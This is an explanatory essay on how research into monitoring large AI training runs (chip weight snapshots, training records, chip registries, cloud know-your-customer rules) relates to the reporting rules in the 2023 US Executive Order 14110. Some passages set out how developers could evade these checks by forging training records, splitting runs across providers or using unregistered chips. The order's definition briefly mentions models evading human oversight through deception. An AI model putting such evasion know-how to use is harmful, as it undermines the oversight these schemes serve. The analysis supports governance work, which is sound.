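# How research on monitoring AI training runs shaped the reporting rules in the October 2023 US Executive Order on AI

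## What the order required companies to report

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from visas to health care, and Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. In section 4.2, which concerns AI training, Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the largest models they were training and the largest computing clusters they held. The department also had to propose rules requiring companies that rent out computing power to report large training runs by foreign customers. A later order rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

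In the years before the order, researchers proposed ways for governments to monitor AI training. Some wanted the chips themselves to keep records that an inspector could check. Others wanted developers, or the companies that rent them computing power, to report large training runs. Section 4.2 of the order takes the second approach and relies entirely on reports.

### Training runs and computing clusters

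An AI model covered by section 4.2 is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to an input. To set the weights during training, a computer runs data through the model, compares the output with a target, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The whole computation that produces a trained model is called a training run.

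Every step of the cycle consists of simple arithmetic, and each addition or multiplication counts as one operation. The order refers to both integer operations, which use whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which use the format computers use for fractions. Much of the research literature abbreviates "floating-point operations" to FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of operations in its training run.

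The order sets thresholds for both total operations and operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip for AI work that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A single A100 would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, the order's main threshold, so developers train on computing clusters, which consist of thousands of AI chips, usually in one data centre, networked fast enough to work on the same model together.

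These clusters are easy to notice. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculated that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's next generation of chip after the A100, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, hardware worth $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts.

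Anyone who knows the set-up of a run can calculate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each, the running time, and the fraction of top speed that the chips reach in practice. A developer can also estimate the total before the run begins from the model's design and the amount of training data. Heim and Koessler point out that developers have good reason to do so, because a leading run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A company that rents out the chips can calculate the compute itself without seeing the developer's code or data.

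When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for counting training compute, and regulators had to decide whether to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. Section 4.2 of the order does not specify whether to include it. Fine-tuning at the time usually added about 1 per cent to the total, so the choice mattered little for thresholds set in powers of ten.

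Before the order, only the developers knew the details of their largest runs. Sastry and colleagues write that the US government typically learned of an advanced model after its public announcement. Satellite images can show most large data centres but not which models run inside, so a government has to get that information from the owner or the developer.

Training compute is worth reporting because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Researchers have measured part of this relationship as "scaling laws", which show that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. The link between compute and danger is much less firm. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of loose correlations from compute to error, from error to capability, and from capability to risk, and they call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. A small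 specialised model may be dangerous and a very large one harmless. They defend compute only as a first filter, because a regulator can apply it cheaply and before the model exists. It also spares small firms, since a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in chip rental, assuming a price they call optimistic. Both papers come from researchers who favour using compute for regulation, so their concessions about its weakness are stronger evidence than their praise.

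### The duties on developers

The duty to report fell on any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. That term is the order's own. The definition, in the text that the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covers a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

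- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Built-in refusals do not take a model outside the definition, because retraining that costs a few hundred dollars can remove them, as Paul Scharre explained in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

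Developers had to report on three matters on an ongoing basis. The first was any current or planned training of such a model, including the physical and cyber security that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and who possessed the finished weights, and how the developers protected them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training.

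The third reporting requirement covered red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Developers had to report how their models performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and what they had done to reduce the risks. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, but reporting had to start within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. Until the guidance was ready, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, on software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them, on the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

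The word "any" in that list meant that a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Heim and Koessler read the whole provision as requiring companies to report on red-teaming and on the security of model weights, but not to do either. They still expected the requirement to push companies to do both, because having nothing to report would look irresponsible.

### The duties on cluster owners and cloud providers

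The order also required companies, individuals and other entities to report any computing cluster above a certain size that they acquired, developed or possessed, even if they trained nothing on it. They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order set out separate rules for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, a business US regulations call Infrastructure as a Service. Tim Fist of CNAS put the US share of the world market at 70 per cent or more, so many foreign developers train on American-owned machines. The Commerce Department had 90 days to propose a regulation, which would not be binding until the department finalized it. The proposal would require US providers to report each time a foreign person did business with them to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled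 activity". Reports would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

Some foreign companies resell American cloud capacity. To cover their customers, the order told Commerce to propose requiring US providers to bar foreign resellers from selling their services unless the resellers reported the same information to the provider, which would pass it to the department. Within 180 days, Commerce also had to propose a know-your-customer rule requiring resellers to establish who their foreign customers are. Resellers would keep customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from. The department could exempt particular providers, resellers or types of account.

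### The interim thresholds

All these duties required a size threshold. The order left the permanent threshold to the Commerce Department and set the following interim one.

| Who reports | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Developers | A model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Developers of models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations |
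| Holders of computing clusters | Machines in a single data centre, connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |
| US cloud providers with foreign customers (under the proposed rules) | A model that requires more than 10^26 operations and is trained on a cluster that meets the conditions in the row above |

In late 2023, reaching 10^20 operations per second took about 50,000 of the best AI chips. Fist estimated for CNAS that a cluster of that size, running at 30 per cent of its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in roughly 40 days. Administration officials cited by Scharre said the 10^26 threshold was intended to cover future models but not existing ones.

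The thresholds fit the definition of a dual-use foundation model awkwardly, because the definition depends on what a model can do and the thresholds depend on how much computation went into training it. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggested in *The AI Executive Order* that the drafters probably regarded any model above the threshold as a dual-use foundation model. That reading is sensible for general models but works badly for biological ones, because a model trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences is usually a narrow tool and would often fail the definition's tests of broad data and wide use.

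Fist noticed a gap in the cloud threshold within days. The provision requires a report only when both conditions hold, so a foreign customer could avoid one by renting a smaller cluster and training the same model for longer. The provision also omits the lower threshold for models trained on biological data, so a foreign customer could train such a model using 10^23 operations without triggering a report.

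The Commerce Department could fix such gaps. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that made models and clusters subject to reporting, and to update them regularly. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence before defining them. The Secretary could also revise the criteria in the cloud rules.

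Biden imposed the reporting rules for developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. For cloud providers, he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his letter to the Speaker of the House, cites an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dates from 2015. This legal basis helps explain why the cloud provisions cover only foreign customers and refer to malicious cyber activity.

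### What section 4.2 did not contain

No company needed a licence to train a model or approval to release one. Scharre observed that the order also left open what would happen if the government judged a company's reported safety measures inadequate.

Section 4.2 required reports but set up no inspections, although the law behind it appears to provide for both. The order does not name the provision of the Defense Production Act it relies on, but the Institute for Law & AI, in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, identifies it as most likely section 705. That section allows the president to require reports and to inspect records, "premises or property". It is unclear whether a court would have accepted routine visits to data centres under that wording, since even continuous reporting was an unusual use of section 705. The government had mostly used it for one-off surveys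 of an industry.

The order imposed no duties specific to chipmakers. Nvidia would have had to report a large enough cluster of its own, but it did not have to record where its chips went or build anything into them. Section 5.3 does deal with semiconductors, but *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarises that section as being about competition and help for start-ups and small firms.

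Section 4.2 also provided no technical means of checking whether a report was true. Commerce would have no chip records, saved weights or outside audit to test a developer's stated training compute against. Officials could have made rough comparisons. Sastry and colleagues note that a cluster's specifications show whether it could train a model of a given size, so officials might have questioned a company that reported a huge cluster and no large runs. A cloud provider's report would also have given them a source other than the developer. But the order did not call for such comparisons, and comparing two companies' statements is much less reliable than measuring the compute directly.

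The order adopted the measurement of compute and a duty to report it, but no means of verifying the reports. How much the earlier research influenced either choice is harder to establish. Design studies show what researchers had proposed by October 2023, and prototypes show whether the chip-based proposals were ready for use. Measurements of computing power indicate which models and clusters the thresholds would cover. Dated proposals can be compared with the order's text, but a close resemblance may have more than one explanation, and the best evidence of influence is accounts of how officials drafted the order. The rulemaking record and the results of self-reporting help answer a later question, which is how much the government could learn from reports it could not check.

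## Design studies: verifying training runs through the chips

In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, published a plan for checking the kind of report that section 4.2 of the order would later require. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* is the most detailed proposal for verifying training runs published before the order. Its title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from the AI company DeepMind.

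Shavit asks how a government could be confident that nobody had used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke its rules, and how two countries could check each other in the same way. The scheme must not affect consumer devices and must keep the developer's model, data and settings confidential.

Shavit proposes inspecting chips. No inspector could examine every AI chip in a country, so the inspector would take a random sample and look for evidence that any chip in it was used in a forbidden training run. This works only if the chips keep some trace of their past work, the developer can explain that trace, and the inspector has a complete list of chips to sample from. Each of the plan's three parts, which Shavit designed but did not build, meets one of these conditions.

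### Weight snapshots saved by the chip

While a model trains, its weights sit in the chips' fast memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of it. Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, should occasionally, at random times, save a copy of that portion, called a weight snapshot, to long-term storage.

A model's exact weights at any point in training depend on everything earlier in the run, including the starting values, the data and its order, and the developer's settings. Two different runs will practically never pass through the same weights, so a snapshot of the weights can serve as a fingerprint of the run that produced it.

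The inspector can use the fingerprint without seeing the weights. A standard cryptographic tool called a hash turns any file into a short code. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A developer can therefore give the inspector the hash of a snapshot, which commits the developer to those weights without revealing them.

Snapshots can be rare. If each chip saves one every ten days on average, someone who borrows a few chips for a weekend will probably leave no snapshots. A run that occupies 3,000 chips leaves about 300 a day, and the developer would have to keep all of them from the inspector to hide it.

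All this depends on firmware that the chip's owner cannot switch off or alter, even after having the chip for years. Well before Shavit, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips. It concentrated on secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a processor that protect code and data from the rest of the machine. Engineers had already run machine learning inside enclaves, but more slowly than usual and on general-purpose hardware rather than AI chips. An enclave has to protect a computation while it runs, which is more demanding for the chip than Shavit's firmware, which lets the computation proceed as usual and only takes an occasional copy.

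### Training records kept by the developer

A snapshot is a long list of numbers, and an inspector can't learn anything about the run from it alone. The second part of the plan therefore requires developers to keep a record of each model's training, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the training data, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run.

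For each snapshot a chip has logged, the developer has to produce the matching record. The inspector and the developer then test the record together, under secure conditions, by repeating part of the training. They start from a checkpoint, train on the data the record lists next, and check whether the resulting weights match the snapshot. The inspector also needs assurance that no other valid record could have led to the same weights. Once a record passes, the inspector can check it for compliance, for instance by calculating the training compute from it.

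Jia and colleagues designed the method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and a verifier re-runs the training between some of them. Developers already save checkpoints in case a machine fails, so the extra work is small. The main burden is storage, which equals the number of checkpoints multiplied by the size of the model. Saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage but can make the check less accurate.

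### A directory of chip owners

A developer could defeat both parts by training on chips that the inspector does not know about. Shavit therefore adds a directory of who owns every AI chip. He considers it practical because very few manufacturers make the most advanced data-centre chips. A government could register each chip where it is made and track it through later sales.

Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory and physically examine them to confirm that the listed owner still had each chip and that its log was complete and accurate. An owner who refused an inspection or could not produce a chip would come under suspicion for that reason alone.

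Nuclear arms control illustrates why the directory matters. Mauricio Baker found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) that an inspection system built around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

Other researchers proposed a chip directory on its own, as a way to enforce US export controls. Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, wanted sellers to register each controlled chip with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, using an identity number assigned during manufacture. BIS would then check at random that the registered owners still had their chips. Six days before the order, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) set out the logistics. Every two weeks, BIS would draw numbers from the register, and the owners would mail those chips to a nearby US government office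 at short notice. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for tampering, and return it within a day or two. CNAS put the cost at about $11 million a year.

These inspections would show who held a chip but not what it had computed. They use a simpler form of Shavit's arithmetic. CNAS assumed that a million chips had been exported and calculated how many BIS would have to check for a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing. With one chip in a hundred missing, each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and the chance that 229 checks all find nothing wrong is 10 per cent.

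### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Shavit's inspectors look for chips that carry a snapshot from a forbidden run. The share of such chips, *q*, takes the place of the missing one in a hundred. The formula has two steps:

*q* = (*H* / (*μ* × *T* × *C*)) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*_m))

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

The values in the last column apply the formula to the order's main threshold and to H100s that each perform 10^15 operations per second.

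| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Operations in the training run | 10^26 |
| *μ* | Operations that one chip performs in a day at top speed | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| *T* | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| *C* | Number of chips in the stock | 100,000 |
| *f* | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *T*_m | Days between rounds of inspection | 30 |
| *p* | Required chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
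| *n* | Chips to inspect over the length of the run | 75 |

The first bracket is the share of the chip stock that the run uses. One H100 at top speed performs 3.15 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 operations needs 3,171 chips for a year, or 3.17 per cent of the stock.

The second bracketed term is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot since the last round. A chip that saves an average of 0.1 snapshots a day will save an average of three in 30 days. The chance that it has saved none in that time is e^−3, or about 5 per cent, so the chance that it has saved at least one is about 95 per cent.

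Multiplying the two gives a *q* of 3.01 per cent, so each randomly chosen chip has a 97 per cent chance of showing nothing. According to the second line of the formula, inspectors need 75.3 chips, or six or seven a month, to reduce the chance that none of them reveals the run to 10 per cent.

The same method reproduces the paper's results. Shavit lists 60 chips a year for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and the formula gives 59.0. (His caption says the run lasts 30 days, but the number matches a run of 365 days with inspections every 30 days.) Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice *H*, so to be sure of catching a run exactly at the order's threshold, inspectors would have to set *H* at 5 × 10^25, which raises the number to about 152 chips a year.

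Seventy-five or 152 chips is a light load. By CNAS's count, BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on exported goods of all kinds in 2021. How far the number moves depends on which assumption changes:

| Change to the example | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| The developer finishes the run in 30 days | 61 |
| The chips reach only 30 per cent of top speed | 22 |
| Chips save a snapshot every 100 days on average | 279 |
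| Inspectors want a 99 per cent chance of catching the run | 151 |
| The stock is one million chips | 763 |

A developer gains little by changing the pace of the run. It would need more than 38,000 chips to finish in a month, and five random checks during that month would probably find one of them. Spreading the work thinly does not help either. If all 100,000 chips spent about one day a month on the run, roughly 9,000 would save a snapshot each month, compared with 3,000 if the developer used as few chips as possible. The formula assumes the developer makes its best choice, using few chips at top speed for a long time. Real runs fall well short of top speed, so they need more chips and are easier to detect.

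The number of chips matters much more, because the number of inspections grows in proportion to it. Shavit estimated that a worldwide scheme would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. He assumed ten million chips and a run of about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's threshold. With these inputs, the formula gives roughly 76 inspectors for a 90 per cent chance of detection and roughly 230 for 99.9 per cent, so his estimate probably uses the stricter standard. With the same assumptions, detecting runs of 10^26 operations would take about 23 inspectors.

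Speed of detection is a weaker point. With 75 checks a year, inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a year-long run by its end, but only about a 17 per cent chance in the first month and 68 per cent by the middle of the year. The developer might well have a finished model before anyone noticed. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) adopts the nuclear arms control standard that inspectors should detect a serious violation in time to respond to it. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within its first month, inspectors would need to check 75 chips every month, or about 900 a year. That is still manageable, at least for a stock of this size.

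So the labour of inspection would not be the main obstacle, and a design study is a good way to establish that, because anyone can redo the calculation. But the calculation cannot test its own assumptions, which are that every chip saves genuine snapshots, that the directory is complete, and that an inspector can always recognise a false record. If a developer could reliably forge records, inspecting ten times as many chips would not help. The calculation also cannot establish what the firmware would cost, or whether chipmakers and governments would agree to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes Shavit's scheme as a "high-level proposal". That is fair, because the scheme gives much more detail about how the parts fit together than about how to build them.

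### The problems Shavit left open

The hardest problem was proving that a training record is authentic. Shavit specified what a solution would have to do but did not provide one. Four months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) stated that the March paper "defines, but does not solve" the problem.

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating part of it and comparing the results. They can afford to repeat only short stretches, because a government that routinely repeated whole runs would spend as much on computing as all the developers it was auditing. They also have to accept a near match, because small irregularities in the hardware make every run come out slightly different.

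A dishonest developer can exploit both limits. It can invent checkpoints and hope that the inspector repeats other parts of the run. It can claim that the run started from weights very close to the final ones, which makes a long run look short. Or it can construct artificial training data that pushes the weights in whatever direction fits its false account.

The method that Shavit borrowed from Jia and colleagues is not enough to verify training runs, because it was designed for an easier task. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop a thief from claiming a model without paying to train it, so forging a record only had to cost more than honest training. A company or state hiding a forbidden run might willingly pay more. Other researchers had also found ways to cheat the original method.

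A rigorous alternative, in principle, is for the computer to use cryptography to prove mathematically that it performed the stated calculation. Choi and colleagues note that such methods are far too slow for training a large model. They proposed quicker checks instead, which they describe as not provably robust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still counted cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that need basic research.

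The second open problem was distinguishing AI training from other computing. The firmware copies whatever is in the chip's memory, and data-centre chips also run finished models and scientific simulations. An owner could hide a training run by saying that a snapshot of it came from a climate model. The inspector would need a way to test that claim without a training record, since the owner would be denying that any training took place.

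Mittelsteadt had worked on a similar problem in weapons. He wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that AI did not control certain functions of a machine, such as a drone's decision to fire. They would look for AI chips and trace which parts of the machine each one controlled. A sensor would then record the radiation that electronics give off as code runs, and a change in the pattern would suggest that someone had altered the approved software. An advantage of this method is that it does not rely on the chip's own firmware. It suits a drone, which runs the same program for years, but not a data centre, where customers run new code every day and there is no approved pattern to compare against.

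The third problem was that older chips without the necessary security features cannot keep a trustworthy log, so a developer could collect them for a run it wanted to hide. The directory would at least show who had them, and each new generation of chips would make them a smaller share of the total. For some years, though, a government would have to either accept the risk of hidden runs or make owners replace working hardware. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the possible need to replace insecure chips as a drawback.

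Consumer hardware leaves a similar gap, but a deliberate one. Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming processors with 33 H100s in theoretical computing power. At that ratio, the year-long run in the example would take about 9,600 gaming processors, none of which would be in the directory. Linking that many with fast enough connections to train one model would be difficult, and buying them would be hard to hide, but the inspections would not detect the run.

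### How reports fit into the scheme

Shavit proposed chip inspections as a supplement to reporting, not a replacement for it. Reporting requirements are first on his list of the kinds of rule his system could enforce. The law would require developers to report their large runs, and the inspections would make it risky for them to file a false report.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but tells the government that it used less than 10^26. Its chips saved snapshots throughout the training, and the developer has to supply a training record that explains them. An accurate record would reveal the real total, so the developer would have to falsify it to hide the extra computation. An inspector should be able to detect the false record by repeating part of the training, provided that the problem of authenticity has been solved.

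The developer might instead report nothing, withhold the snapshots, and hope that no inspector picked one of the roughly 6,300 chips in the run. With 75 checks over the year on a stock of 100,000 chips, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one of these is about 99 per cent. The remaining option is to use chips outside the directory. Its success would depend on how well the government has tracked sales.

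Baker and colleagues later divided verification along the same line. One task is to confirm that companies or states use computing power as they declare. The other is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. Both start from a declaration, by which they mean a self-report.

Governments have so far written rules only for the declarations. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act and the UK's voluntary arrangements, like the order, rely on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. Section 4.2 of the order also did not require cluster owners to report the identity of individual chips, so an inspector would have had no list to sample from.

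## Design studies: monitoring through developers and cloud providers

Shavit designed his inspections to check what developers told the government. Other researchers, some of whom started years earlier, studied what developers and cloud providers should have to report to the government, and who else might notice a false report. They drew more on banking rules and company disclosure than on arms control, and few of their proposals needed new hardware.

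### From voluntary accounts to a duty to report

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* made recommendations on secure chips and on measuring training compute. Developers often published compute figures in their research papers, but the figures were hard to compare because there was no common method for calculating them. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and an operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers. A project may also use several kinds of chip or start from a model that someone else trained. The report recommended that one or more AI companies account for the compute in a single project in great detail and say whether others could do the same. It did not recommend a general duty to do this, because the accounting would cost money and its benefits were uncertain.

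In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI progress continuously, much as they measure inflation or road traffic, using research papers, standard tests and products already on sale. Officials would estimate from published papers how many computing operations a result had taken and roughly what it had cost, and would track who controlled the computing power. Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so their system would have missed any training run that a company kept secret. This was a serious gap because *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had already predicted that commercial developers would weigh openness against secrecy.

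By July 2023 the proposals had become more demanding. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested that regulators could require companies to report on their models and how they build them, as US securities law requires companies to file annual and quarterly financial reports. They wanted reporting to start before a model's release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development and thieves can copy the weights before then. They also wanted regulators to collect only what they clearly needed, because details of the leading models would be valuable to an adversary.

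Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of training compute as an initial test for which models the rules should cover. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. A footnote in the version of 7 November 2023 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any model had used by then. That version appeared eight days after the order, so the footnote is not evidence that researchers proposed the number first.

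### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Banks must verify their clients' identities and report suspicious activity. Microsoft, itself a cloud provider, had asked Congress for a similar rule for AI. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Egan and Heim worked out what such a scheme would require of cloud providers.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and having the government review it regularly. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would affect only a handful of customers. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, and can convert the running count into operations. Egan and Heim proposed warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the full threshold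 without passing identity checks would lose access. The checks would cover the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it.

The provider would keep most of this information and tell the government only about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, such as a firm on a US sanctions list, one with unclear funding, or one that wanted far more compute than the leading models had needed. Egan and Heim recommended an executive order as the legal basis, possibly one that President Donald Trump had signed in 2021 on identifying cloud customers.

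Egan and Heim used banking as a warning as well as a model. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the banks' duty to report, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but customers also became more evasive, and some split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial penalties for deliberate violations and expected some customers to split up their training runs. This history is better evidence than most of the material in these studies because it concerns a reporting law that was in force, and it suggests that compliance can depend heavily on enforcement.

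| Proposal | Who would report, and what | To whom | Threshold | How a false report would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | AI developers, voluntarily: the compute used in a project | Left open | None | An auditor compares the reported compute with the computing power the developer has |
| Whittlestone and Clark | Nobody: officials gather public data | Not applicable | None | There are no company reports to check, but officials can test products on sale |
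| Anderljung and colleagues | AI developers: their models, how they build them, and serious accidents | A regulator, new or existing | A very large amount of training compute | Audits, site investigations and whistleblowers |
| Egan and Heim | Cloud providers: high-risk customers | A new unit in the Commerce Department | About the compute used for GPT-4 | Spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and providers comparing their records |

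Audits and site visits need trained staff, and a whistleblower may never come forward. A government could more easily check a developer's reports against cloud providers' records, because the providers already track what each customer uses.

### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), published five months after the order, gives the most detailed account of these records. It draws on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers about the data they collect.

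| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details and IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, how they are networked, and hours of use | Yes, for setting up the machines and for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Often, for maintenance | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
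| How hard each chip is working | Sometimes | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| The customer's code, data and model settings | No | Not applicable |

A provider knows a customer's purpose only if the customer states it or other records suggest it. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some sell "confidential computing", which uses secure enclaves to make looking technically impossible. A provider can count a customer's operations but normally cannot tell whether the data was gene sequences or ordinary text, so it normally cannot tell whether the order's lower threshold for biological models applies.

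### From chip-hours to a limit on training compute

Even a cloud provider that doesn't know what a customer is running can calculate the most compute that any one training run could have used. If a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 100 days, and each chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second, as in the earlier example, a single run could have used at most about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

1. The customer has used 40,000 × 100 × 24 = 96 million chip-hours.
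2. In one hour at top speed, a chip performs 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^18 operations.
3. The customer can have performed at most 96 million × 3.6 × 10^18 operations, or about 3.5 × 10^26.

This total is the most computing the customer could have done on those chips, so no single run there can have exceeded it. Real training runs slower than the chips' top speed. At 34 per cent of that speed, the rate Heim and colleagues assume in one of their own examples, the customer would have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, still above the order's threshold.

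Now suppose the customer says that its largest run took only 5 × 10^25 operations, so it had nothing to report. Egan and Heim point out that developers also use rented chips for trial runs, and that their total use may be two to four times the compute of the training run itself. A bill for 1.2 × 10^26 operations could therefore reflect a training run of roughly 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, which makes the customer's figure plausible. The provider has good reason to ask questions, but the bill alone doesn't prove that the customer's claim is false.

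Chip-hours are more useful for ruling customers out. A run of 10^26 operations needs at least 27.8 million H100-hours, so a customer that has used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold on those chips alone. This figure assumes 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training at the time. It would halve to 13.9 million with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. The order counted operations without specifying the length of the numbers, so this calculation also has the comparison problem that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* raised in 2020.

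The number of chips needed to reach the order's threshold also depends on the chip speed assumed. Heim and colleagues put it at around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent of top speed. If the top speed is 10^15 operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough. Their figure implies a top speed more than a third lower, so a regulator would have to tell providers which speed to use.

### Telling training from other work

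To check whether the customer in the example was telling the truth, the provider would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing. A very large training run is fairly distinctive because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet.

Researchers have tested whether software can recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues describe software that was trained on records from more than 3,000 computing jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because the researchers who tested it had run most of the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer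 to a regulator. The test shows that the records contain useful information about the type of model, but it provides little evidence of how well the software would work when customers try to hide what they are doing.

Heim and colleagues therefore suggest combining the records with a statement from the customer. The customer in the example might declare that it had trained several smaller models. The provider could then check whether the 40,000 chips had worked in separate groups or all together for most of the 100 days. If the declaration did not match the records, the provider could ask for an explanation or alert the regulator. It could also refuse to supply enough chips for a reportable run until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

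A customer might respond by splitting a training run among several providers to keep each share below the threshold. It could train for a month with one, save a checkpoint and continue with another. Heim and colleagues expect this to be difficult because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, and a developer would need more than ten providers to hide that much. Their argument works for a run of 10^27 operations, but a run of 1.5 × 10^26 would need only two providers.

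Egan and Heim also recommend monitoring the speed of a customer's cluster, not only the customer's total use. If a customer split a reportable run among several providers, each might then notice a cluster large enough for such a run, even though its own share stayed below the threshold. To add the shares together, providers would have to exchange information about their customers. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on which ones would be allowed.

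The most serious weakness is that cloud records would be least useful for the companies most likely to train a model above 10^26 operations. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so the developer's and provider's reports would come from the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to their computing suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon respectively. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. For developers with their own data centres, they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

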